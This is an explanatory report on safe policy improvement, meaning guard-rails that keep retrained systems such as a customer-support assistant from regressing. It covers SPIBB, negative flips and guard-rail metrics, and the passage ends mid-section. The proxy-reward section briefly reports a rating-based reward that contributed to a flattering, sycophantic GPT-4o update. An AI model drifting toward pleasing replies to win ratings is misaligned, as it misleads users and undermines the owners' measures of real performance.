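# Safe policy improvement for deployed learning systems: how guard-rails prevent updates from causing regressions

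## What a regression is and what the guard-rails do

Safe policy improvement is the problem of updating a working system without making it worse. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The problem arises wherever an organisation learns a new decision rule from the records of its current one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give online marketing, inventory control, health informatics and computational finance as examples. They observe that a manager in such a field will usually refuse to deploy an untested rule without some assurance of how it compares with the rule in use.

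An update causes a regression when the new version does worse than the old one on something the system's owners meant to preserve. Guard-rails are the restrictions on training, tests before release and controls after release that owners use to try to stop regressions. Some regressions are easier to undo than others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that a company may be unable to patch thousands of separate devices quickly, and that in crop management or clinical testing the result of a decision may take years to appear. A bad update can remain in use until the devices are patched or the results appear.

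### A support assistant and its monthly update

Suppose a shop runs an automated support assistant that answers each customer message with one of several prepared replies: asking for the order number, tracing the parcel, offering a refund or handing the case to a person. The assistant chooses according to its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each reply in each situation. For a customer with a late parcel, the policy might give 90% to tracing it, 9% to handing the case over and 1% to offering an immediate refund.

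At the end of every month, the company retrains the assistant on that month's conversations. The version in service is the baseline policy, and the retrained version is the candidate policy. The baseline is also the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that generated the training data.

The usual model of such a system is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (here, the conversation so far and the details of the order), actions (the replies), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after a given reply in a given state) and rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 when the customer confirms that the problem is solved, and 0 at every other step. The return of a conversation is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, the return is 1 for a case solved at the first reply, 0.95² ≈ 0.90 for a case solved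 at the third, and 0 for a case never solved. A policy's performance is its expected return, the average over all the conversations it would have. Suppose the baseline's performance is 0.70.

The company does not know the transition probabilities and has only its logs, which record the state, reply, reward and next state for each step. Training from a fixed record like this, with no new interaction, is called offline or batch reinforcement learning. The logs contain what happened after each reply the assistant gave, but not what would have happened after a different reply.

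*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of roughly this kind that Airbnb runs. A language model drafts replies for human support agents. The agents mark which of two drafts they prefer, whether they would use it and whether the model drew on the right documents, and the company retrains the model on those marks. In a pilot with 40 agents and more than 5,000 cases, the time between updates fell from three months to weeks. Updating more often lets the company correct faults sooner, but it also creates more chances to introduce new ones.

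### How retraining makes a working system worse

One cause of regressions is limited data. For example, the logs might contain ten rarely used replies to the late-parcel complaint, each tried three times and each with a true success rate of 60%. The usual reply solves 80% of cases, measured over thousands of conversations. Each rare reply has a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance of succeeding all three times, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is about 91%. If one does, a training procedure that treats the observed averages as true success rates will switch every late-parcel customer to that reply, and the success rate will drop from 80% to 60%.

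In longer interactions, training methods commonly estimate the value of a state from the estimated values of the states that follow it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that an error about a rarely recorded action can therefore spread through the rest of the learning. Laroche and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where the baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times, generating a new dataset and training on it each time. Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline made some moves so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learner exploited flukes in those few records. On a simulated helicopter task that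 required a neural network, ordinary learning did worse than the baseline even on average.

A proxy reward causes a different sort of harm. The company wants to solve its customers' problems, but it can record only clicks, ratings or confirmations. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues found that training on the agents' clearer preferences raised a helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only preferences for drafts that the agents had also adopted, the citation score rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718, still above the baseline but well below 0.766. User ratings can cause similar problems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks may have contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within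 days. Even unlimited data would not fix this problem, because it would give a perfect estimate of the proxy, not of whether customers' problems were solved.

The third cause is that a changed policy changes the situations it meets. Suppose the baseline hands every angry customer to a person at the second message. The logs then contain almost no angry customer's fifth message, so a candidate that handles those conversations itself will soon be choosing replies in states it has hardly seen. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) treats the mix of states as dependent on the policy and recalls a standard result on how much harm an update can do. Suppose the estimated value of every state is within ε of the truth, and the new policy always takes the action that looks best by those estimates. The value of a state can still fall by as much as 2γε/(1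 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual loss may be smaller than this upper bound, but an error of 0.01 is optimistic for states that barely occur in the logs. More recently, *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes approximation errors as often misleading greedy updates of this type.

### The criterion

Safe policy improvement, or SPI, puts the demand on an update into one line:

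P(performance of new ≥ performance of baseline − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

The new policy performs at most ζ worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin ζ is the loss in performance the company will tolerate, and the error rate δ is the probability of the guarantee failing that it will accept. If the shop sets ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, it wants a training procedure with at least a 95% chance of producing a policy whose true performance is 0.68 or higher.

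A policy can satisfy the safe policy improvement criterion without improving on the baseline. As Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ζ is slack, so a candidate at 0.69 satisfies the criterion although it is worse than the baseline. A procedure that returns the baseline every month also satisfies it. The criterion therefore works as a constraint on a search for higher performance, and a company that imposed it without such a search would never update.

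A finished policy has one true performance, which is either above 0.68 or below it, but the data the algorithm receives can vary. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) therefore apply δ to the algorithm, which returns a policy below the chosen level at most a fraction δ of the time across the datasets it might have received. They treat calling one particular policy safe as a statement of belief about it given the data. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the probability ranges over the environments that remain plausible given the logs. Both guarantees assume that the future resembles the past. If the shop starts selling furniture in the month after training, Thomas and colleagues would regard the shop's 95% guarantee as approximate at best.

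The SPI criterion measures average performance, which can rise even when some customers get worse results. Say the baseline solves 700 of 1,000 test cases and the candidate solves 740. The candidate may have solved 660 of the original 700 and 80 of the other 300, so 40 customers whom the old version helped would now get no answer. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in five real updates of openly available language models, all of which had raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems that the comparison covered, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of those. An update can therefore meet the SPI criterion comfortably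 and still contain regressions in the wider sense, unless the company adds the particular things it wants to keep to the criterion.

In 2002, before the formula existed, Kakade and Langford asked whether any measure of performance was sure to improve at every update, and how hard it would be to verify that a given update had improved it. Their answer offered insight more than a working safeguard. When Thomas and colleagues tried the resulting method on a small grid problem, it needed more data than their charts could show before it changed the policy even once. Their own 2015 method let the user choose both the acceptable level of performance and the error rate. A year later, Petrik and colleagues called a policy safe if its true performance is no lower than that of the baseline, the policy already in use. In 2019, Laroche and colleagues made a relaxed form of the guarantee practical with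 ordinary computing resources, and applied the idea, without the formal guarantee, to a task that needed a neural network.

### No worse than before

In this literature, "safe" is relative to the baseline. If the shop's baseline wrongly tells one customer in twenty that the refund deadline has passed, a candidate that misleads one in twenty counts as a safe update. A harmful baseline can therefore remain harmful after any number of safe updates. Galesloot and colleagues' main complaint is that the guarantee concerns improvement over a policy assumed to be safe, and sets no minimum level of safety for the result.

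The word "safe" has other established uses, and Laroche and colleagues call it overloaded. In safe exploration, a system learns by trying unfamiliar actions in the real world, and the aim is to prevent serious harm while it does so. The shop's assistant learns from finished conversations, so it does not explore in that sense during training, and its risk begins when it is released.

A guard-rail can also set hard limits on actions. A company might forbid the assistant to disclose another customer's address, whatever the effect on its average return. One way to enforce such limits is a shield, a filter that removes any action whose estimated risk of leading to a forbidden state exceeds a set threshold. Galesloot and colleagues added shields to two SPI methods and tested them on four simulated tasks. In the largest, a maze with moving ghosts, the average return over the worst 1% of shielded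 runs was higher than the average over all unshielded runs, at every dataset size. The baseline in that maze was half a sensible policy and half random moves, so a method that falls back on it also makes random moves. Shields require someone to specify the forbidden states beforehand, which is easy when the danger is a ghost in a maze but much harder when it is a misleading sentence.

SPI guarantees are also weaker than many in learning theory. Most of the guarantees that Steier (2025) surveys in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* concern distance from the best possible policy. But for a policy learned from hospital records, Steier's condition for deployment is that someone can certify, with a stated confidence, that it improves on the status quo. This relative standard is often more practical, since the shop can look up how its present assistant is doing but doesn't know what the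 best possible one would achieve.

### Where the guard-rails sit in one update

While training the candidate for its October update, the shop can cap how far the probabilities of the replies move from the baseline's. Alternatively, it can use SPIBB, which keeps the baseline's choices wherever the logs contain too little data to justify a change. These restrictions directly address limited data, and they also reduce the risk from unfamiliar conversations by keeping the candidate near familiar ones. They do much less to address the problems of a proxy reward, because the candidate can still drift towards pleasing replies in situations where data are plentiful.

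Before release, the shop can test the finished candidate. Off-policy evaluation uses the baseline's logs to estimate how the candidate would have performed. Steier recommends waiting for more data where the logs cover the candidate's behaviour poorly. The shop can also use fixed test sets and human reviewers to look for faults that the reward does not measure. In its 2025 account, OpenAI lists evaluations on stored datasets, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. A test can prevent a regression only if the company has decided beforehand that it will not release a candidate that fails.

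After release, the shop can send a small share of its customers to the candidate, watch complaints and handovers as well as the reward, and restore the September version if they worsen. This provides the first evidence from conversations that the candidate itself has steered, including those angry fifth messages. However, this control can act only after some customers have already had worse service.

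## Deciding what must not get worse

Before it trains the October candidate, the shop has to choose the quantity that must not fall. The SPI criterion, and every estimate and test built on it, covers only that quantity. If the shop chooses the share of cases solved, a 95% guarantee doesn't cover how long customers wait, or whether customers who write in Spanish get the same service as everyone else.

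### Broken cases behind a better average

Suppose the shop runs both versions on the same 1,000 test cases. The baseline solves 800 and the candidate 820, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. The candidate solves 60 cases that the baseline failed, but fails 40 that the baseline solved. Dividing those 40 negative flips by all 1,000 cases gives a negative flip rate of 4%.

The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between fixes and breaks, 60 − 40 = 20. The same gain could come from 20 fixes and no breaks, or from 200 fixes and 180 breaks. The shop has to compare the two versions case by case to find out which happened.

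The measure comes from work on image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of one network, trained on the same labelled photographs from different random starting values. Each copy classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of images with no gain in overall accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with a modern one still introduced errors on 3%.

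Published negative flip rates are not always comparable, because papers may divide by different quantities. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old version got right, so the shop's 4% becomes 40/800 = 5%. Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate, which is the negative flip rate divided by the product of the old version's accuracy and the new version's error rate. That product, here 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4%, is the negative flip rate to expect if the two versions made their mistakes independently. The shop's relative rate is 4/14.4 ≈ 28%, so its candidate breaks far fewer cases than an unrelated system of equal accuracy would.

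Broken cases matter more when people have learned to rely on them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) borrows a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. The paper's compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the shop, this is 760/800 = 95%.

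The researchers then tested how incompatible updates affect people. Online workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. A worker who always accepted would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. When the new version made mistakes on objects that workers had learned to trust it with, worker-AI teams did worse than teams that received no update. An equally accurate update that introduced no new errors improved the teams' results.

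Bansal and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, under which an update must preserve the old version's correct answers only where the user trusts them. If the shop's staff still check the assistant's refund decisions but no longer check its parcel traces, an update that introduces an error in a trace will do more damage than one that introduces an error in a refund decision.

### What recent language models show

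Negative flips are harder to measure in language models because the models' answers vary from one run to the next. If a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, running it twice will produce an apparent negative flip a quarter of the time.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as regressed only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. They compared three possible upgrades on three sets of questions. The average success rate rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions regressed. They chose question sets on which the models still had room to change, so regression rates on an ordinary workload may be lower.

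They also checked what a company would have found by asking each question once. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions appeared to go from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions. The full data contained 202 reliable regressions, so a single run missed more than half of them.

A developer's average may also come from work quite unlike the customer's. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) used fixed prompts to test how well successive models graded the relevance of passages to search queries. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a smaller loss of the same kind in an enterprise search product. The product's tests all passed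 on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, which was enough to break its automated release process.

Average accuracy also hides how consistent a system is. A system that scores 90% might fail occasionally on every case or always fail on the same tenth of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on a stricter score that requires four correct answers to each of the four variants. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only 61% of the time. The measured figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

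Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points below it on the strict score. If two versions of the shop's assistant differed in the same way, a criterion based on single tries would show only the 6.6-point gap. The questions are harder for models than everyday ones because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed.

### Subgroups and the worst runs

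Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 test cases come from customers who write in Spanish. The baseline solves 80 of these and the candidate solves 70. On the other 900 cases, the number solved rises from 720 to 750, so the total still rises from 800 to 820. The shop can catch the Spanish-language drop by applying the criterion separately to those cases, but it has to think of that group beforehand and collect enough cases from it.

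Past updates may be a poor guide to which groups a guard-rail should name. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of small open models on 2,000 exam questions in four subjects, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but in physics more questions became reliably worse than reliably better. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but did worse in law. A user who watched only physics because of the Llama update would have missed the decline in law.

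Some harms don't fall on any group that anyone could name in advance. To detect them, the shop can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen share of runs with the worst results. Suppose the average time to close a case falls from 10 minutes to 9, while the average for the slowest 5% rises from 60 to 90. A criterion on the overall average would accept the candidate, but a criterion on the 5% CVaR would reject it. Xu and Wu cite a similar oversight at OpenAI. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said publicly that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, his team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases in which usage was much higher.

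CVaR needs an outcome that comes in degrees. If the shop records only whether a case was solved, and a fifth of cases go unsolved, the worst 5% score zero under both versions. CVaR also doesn't track which customers are in the tail. The slowest 5% of cases under the candidate may belong to different customers from the slowest 5% under the baseline, so CVaR can improve while some customers become worse off.

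### People who would have fared better before

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make that last group the thing to protect. Their policy-relative harm rate is the probability, among people in a given situation, that the new policy's action leads to a worse outcome than the old policy's action would have:

harm rate in situation x = P(outcome under new action < outcome under old action | x)

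An example with four imaginary patients, who each face two treatment decisions, shows the trade-off between total outcome and harm. Operating on everyone both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

The harm rate resembles the negative flip rate, but the shop cannot count it directly. The shop can run both versions on a test case and see whether the second breaks it, but a real customer receives only one reply, and nobody observes what the other would have done. Suppose a randomised trial shows that the old reply solves 80% of late-parcel cases and the new one 82%. The share of customers whom the old reply would help and the new one would fail could be anywhere from 0% to 18%, the same range as for the 1,000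 test cases. A larger trial would measure the two success rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. Recording more about each customer could narrow it, if the details help to predict which reply works for whom.

Li and colleagues get a single figure by assuming a value for ρ, the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions. In the version they use most, outcomes follow bell curves and the harm rate is

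Φ((old mean − new mean) / σ), where σ² = σ_old² + σ_new² − 2ρσ_oldσ_new

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and σ_old and σ_new are the standard deviations of the two outcomes. Suppose customers rate the old reply 7.0 on average and the new one 7.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives a harm rate of 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5 and 13% if it is 0.9. No one can tell from the data which value is right, so the researchers recommend trying a plausible range. They must also assume that the logs record everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome.

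One method subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with ρ set to 0, the policy with no penalty achieved an average outcome of 6.06 and harmed 27% of patients relative to a fixed reference treatment. A moderate penalty reduced harm to 12% and the outcome to 5.32, and the heaviest penalty reduced them to 6.5% and 5.10. All three policies did better on both measures than the treatment in the records, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and harmed 38% of patients. A clinic starting from that treatment could therefore limit harm strictly and still improve outcomes, but a system that already works well may be much less able to do both.

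### Goal metrics and guard-rail metrics

A goal metric is the quantity the shop wants its update to raise, such as the share of cases solved. A guard-rail metric is a quantity that must not worsen by more than a set margin, such as the share of correct refund decisions or the 5% CVaR of waiting time. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) give the example of a technology company that texts its users to retain them. Retention is the goal metric, and the cost of the messages is a guard-rail. Their definition of safety requires all guard-rail metrics to stay above their floors at once with probability at least 1 − δ, which is more demanding than testing one metric. The goal metric can also be a guard-rail, so that a policy that fails to raise it at least doesn't lower it.

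The negative flip rate can be a guard-rail metric too. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that required the rate to be zero, or at most a fixed constant, and adopts the same form of constraint. Zero is rarely realistic unless the shop keeps the old model. If the shop runs each case only once, a model whose answers vary between runs would fail a zero-flip test even when compared with itself. Training methods designed to reduce flips, such as the one in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), make a low constant more attainable.

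The shop also has to choose a scoring rule. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on following instructions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under a rule that required the exact format and by 0.04 points under one that tolerated small deviations. The shop needs the strict rule if its software reads the assistant's replies, but the tolerant rule is closer to what matters if only customers read them.

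### Setting the margin and the error rate

The margin ζ should reflect how much loss the shop could bear before it noticed and reversed a bad update. With 50,000 conversations a month, ζ = 0.02 allows up to 1,000 more unsolved cases. The same margin can be far too loose for a rarer event. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund in 1% of cases, a margin of 0.02 would let that rate triple. Cho and colleagues set each margin as a proportion of the baseline's value, which avoids some of these mistakes, though a proportion of a very common outcome can still be many people.

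The error rate δ should be smaller when a failure would do serious damage or be hard to undo. A shop that can restore the previous version in an hour can accept a larger δ than a company that must patch thousands of devices by hand.

Strict settings also have a cost, because they block good updates. Suppose a candidate truly fixes 5.5% of cases and breaks 4.5%, so that it is one point better than the baseline. On 1,000 test cases, the measured gain has a standard error of about one point. The shop releases the candidate only if the measured gain, minus an allowance for chance, is above −ζ. The allowance is 1.645 standard errors for δ = 0.05 and 2.326 for δ = 0.01. The chance that this better candidate passes is then:

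| Margin | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0 | 26% | 9% |
| ζ = 0.01 | 64% | 37% |
| ζ = 0.02 | 91% | 75% |

With no margin and δ = 0.01, the shop would refuse this improvement about 91% of the time. A wider margin also lets more bad candidates through. At δ = 0.05, a candidate that is truly one point worse passes 26% of the time with ζ = 0.02, but only 0.4% of the time with ζ = 0. More data makes this tradeoff less severe. With 4,000 test cases, the better candidate's chance of passing at ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05 rises from 26% to 64%.

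Guard-rails on small groups are the hardest to pass. If the candidate is also one point better for the 100 Spanish-language cases, it has only a 24% chance of passing that group's guard-rail, even with ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. With five separate groups of that size, it would pass all five about once in 1,200 attempts. The shop could collect more cases from each group, accept wider margins, or reserve formal guarantees for the few groups where a loss would matter most and have people review the rest.

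## Changing behaviour only where the logged data are sufficient

Once the shop has settled its criterion, it can train the October candidate. SPI with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the baseline's behaviour wherever the logs contain too few examples, to guard against flukes in a handful of records. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline.

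### How SPIBB works

The algorithm deals in state-action pairs, such as one particular reply in one particular situation. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each pair occurs in the logs.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ examples, where N∧ is a threshold that the user chooses.
3. Build a model of the environment from the logs, taking the observed average rewards and the observed frequencies of each next state as if they were the true ones.
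4. Search for the policy that performs best in this model, among those that give every marked pair exactly the probability it had under the baseline.

The search in step 4 alternates between two calculations. The first computes the value of every action, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the current policy. The second updates the policy in each state by copying the baseline's probabilities for the marked actions and giving all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value. The search repeats both until the policy stops changing. The whole procedure takes about as long as ordinary training on the same model.

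Suppose a customer reports a damaged item, and the assistant can offer a replacement, a partial refund or a voucher. For this example, let the value of a reply be the profit in pounds that the customer goes on to bring. The shop introduced the voucher on the last day of the month, so the logs contain only three examples of it, although the baseline now offers it to a fifth of these customers. One of the three placed an order worth £27 in profit and the other two bought nothing, which makes an average of £9. With N∧ = 20, the two training methods produce these probabilities:

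| Reply | Baseline | Examples | Estimated value | Ordinary training | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.5 | 400 | £1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial refund | 0.3 | 60 | £1.40 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Voucher | 0.2 | 3 | £9.00 | 1 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training produces a policy that offers everyone a voucher because of one large order. SPIBB keeps the voucher's probability at 0.2 and moves the other 0.8 to the partial refund, which has 60 logged examples.

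If a voucher is really worth only £0.50, the baseline earns £1.02 per customer, ordinary training £0.50 and SPIBB £1.22. If it is really worth £9, the baseline earns £2.72 and SPIBB £2.92. SPIBB gains £0.20 over the baseline in both cases, because the two policies offer the voucher equally often and its value cancels out of the comparison. In the second case the shop gives up a lot of profit, since offering everyone a voucher would have earned £9 per customer. But because it still offers some vouchers, the next month's logs will contain about 90 more examples at the same volume of complaints, enough for SPIBB to change how often it offers them.

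### A variant that can drop doubtful actions

Laroche and colleagues call the version above Πb-SPIBB. They also tested a relaxed variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, which can lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. With the voucher's estimated value at £9, both versions give the same policy. If the three customers had instead brought an average of £0.50, the standard version would still offer the voucher to a fifth of customers, but the variant would stop offering it and give everyone a partial refund.

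If the estimate of £0.50 is right, the variant earns £1.40 per customer and the standard version earns £1.22. But if the three customers were unrepresentative and a voucher is really worth £9, the variant still earns £1.40 while the baseline earns £2.72. The variant and the baseline no longer offer the voucher equally often, so its value doesn't cancel out when they are compared, and an error in an estimate based on three customers can cause a large loss. This is why the safety proof for standard SPIBB does not apply to the variant.

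In most of the experiments, the variant nevertheless did better than the standard version, even in the worst runs. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. An action the baseline seldom takes is usually a poor one, so dropping it usually helps. When they generated the logs with random moves instead, the standard version did slightly better. They also suggest that the standard version may suit systems that are retrained repeatedly, because it continues to gather data about rare actions.

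### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, standard SPIBB satisfies the SPI criterion at any chosen error rate δ, with a margin of

ζ = [4·V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / N∧) × ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ)] − estimated gain

The main text of the 2019 paper puts the logarithm outside the square root, but its appendix and later papers put it inside, as this report does.

V_max is the largest possible size of the expected return, |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The square root bounds the error in the model's transition probabilities for a pair with N∧ examples. Because N∧ is under the root, halving the error takes four times as many examples. The product |S|·|A| appears because the bound has to hold for every pair at once. The factor 2^|S| appears because an action might lead to any state, and the bound has to cover every possible set of states. The factor 1/(1 − γ),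 which is 20 when γ is 0.95, allows for errors accumulating over many steps.

The last term is the amount by which the new policy outperforms the baseline in the estimated model. The baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB searches, so this term can't be negative and can only reduce ζ.

An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues required enough examples of every action in every state. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, some state-action pairs were too rare for this theorem to guarantee anything. SPIBB needs N∧ examples only of the pairs whose probabilities it can change.

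In a long conversation, unlike in the voucher example, the copied replies affect which situations arise later, so the model must still predict where they lead. The proof therefore treats each stretch of copied behaviour as part of the environment, so that choosing an unmarked reply includes whatever the baseline does before the next unmarked choice. The logs show where those stretches end up, provided the baseline generated the logs. The damaged-item example doesn't meet this condition, because the assistant offered no vouchers for most of the month. Laroche and colleagues departed from it further by using logs of random moves in their gridworld. SPIBB still did much better than the other methods, but it was not completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the logs contained 20 or fewer attempts.

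SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities. The shop can get them from its old assistant, but a hospital learning from doctors' past decisions has no record of them. Galesloot and colleagues estimate them using a method that Simão and colleagues proposed in 2020. It takes each action's frequency in the logs as its probability, and treats all actions as equally likely in a state that never occurs. In the damaged-item example, this would put the voucher's baseline probability at 3/463, or 0.6%, so SPIBB would almost stop offering it. The estimate reflects the assistant's average behaviour over the month, not its current settings.

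### How SPIBB performed in simulations

Laroche and colleagues first tried SPIBB on the grid of 25 squares where ordinary offline learning sometimes produced catastrophic policies. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise goes sideways or backwards, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the opposite corner. For the Π≤b variant, the average over the worst 1% of the 100,000 runs stayed above the baseline at every dataset size. Standard SPIBB did slightly worse, falling just below the baseline only when N∧ was low and the datasets were the smallest, with ten attempts each. With N∧ = 20, both versions were more cautious on small datasets and still came close to the best possible performance on large ones.

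The researchers then tested baselines of different quality in randomly generated environments. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best possible, almost any change was an improvement, so ordinary learning and a penalty-based method did best both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was nine-tenths of the way, only the two SPIBB versions were safe in the worst 1% of runs. The shop is closer to this second case, since it presumably deployed its assistant because it worked reasonably well.

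The third test was a simulated helicopter that had to land near a target. Positions and speeds rarely repeat exactly, so nearly every state-action pair would have a count of zero or one. The researchers instead used pseudo-counts, in which each logged use of the same action adds a number between 0 and 1, depending on how close its state was to the current one. They combined this with DQN, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate the values of actions. The baseline was a partly trained network with some randomness added. Plain DQN scored below the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in the worst 10% of runs. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with N∧ as low as 1, and in the worst 10% of runs once N∧ reached 8.

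The theorem does not cover this version, which depends on how closeness is measured. Ordinary distance works well for a helicopter's position, but the shop would need a way to measure how similar two complaints are. If a polite complaint and a furious one counted as nearly identical, the pseudo-counts would overstate the evidence about both.

### Penalising uncertain actions instead

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) sorts SPI algorithms into two families. One, which includes SPIBB, restricts which policies the algorithm may choose. The other allows any policy but lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions.

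The simplest penalty-based method is the reward-adjusted MDP, or RaMDP, which goes back to Petrik and colleagues. In the adjustable form that Laroche and colleagues tested, it replaces each estimated reward with

estimated reward − κ / √(number of examples)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. In the damaged-item example, the penalties are 0.05κ for the replacement, 0.13κ for the partial refund and 0.58κ for the voucher. If κ is below about 15, the voucher still has the highest adjusted value, and RaMDP offers it to everyone. If κ is higher, the replacement comes out on top, because the penalty on the partial refund has also become large. No value of κ selects the partial refund.

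Laroche and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their gridworld. With κ at 0.003, RaMDP matched the best SPIBB version on average. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it penalised unfamiliar squares so heavily that the agent avoided the goal. According to the method's theory, κ should have been about 100. Even at the best setting, some runs on small datasets were catastrophic despite the good average. On the helicopter task, they found no setting at which RaMDP came close to the baseline.

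Robust MDPs are a more elaborate form of pessimism. The algorithm considers every model of the environment within a stated error of the estimated one, and picks the policy that performs best in the worst of those models. In the gridworld, this produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid. The logs contained plenty of data about the middle, so the algorithm could predict reliably that staying there would earn a reward of zero. The route to the goal was less certain, and in the worst model it was dangerous.

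One problem with this criterion is that it measures only the new policy's performance, even though an environment that is bad for the new policy may be just as bad for the baseline. Petrik and colleagues therefore also considered the worst-case difference between the two policies, but they proved that maximising it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in general. They proposed an approximation but did not prove its accuracy. SPIBB does not try to find the best policy by this criterion, which allows it to run quickly and have a proven guarantee.

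Scholl and colleagues compared nine algorithms by running each one 10,000 times on randomly generated environments and on a task called Wet Chicken. In Wet Chicken, the reward increases as a boat floats closer to a waterfall, but the boat returns to the start if it goes over. The penalty-based methods had the best averages, especially with large datasets. The restricting methods generally had the best results in the worst 1% of runs, especially with small datasets. The main exception was DUIPI, a penalty-based method that subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation of each action's value. It had the best worst-case results on the random environments when data were plentiful, but did poorly on Wet Chicken. Because of their better averages, the penalty-based methods suit a company that can reverse a bad update quickly.

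### A softer rule and the flaw in its proof

SPIBB treats a pair with 19 examples as untouchable and a pair with 20 as fully reliable. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cut-off with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

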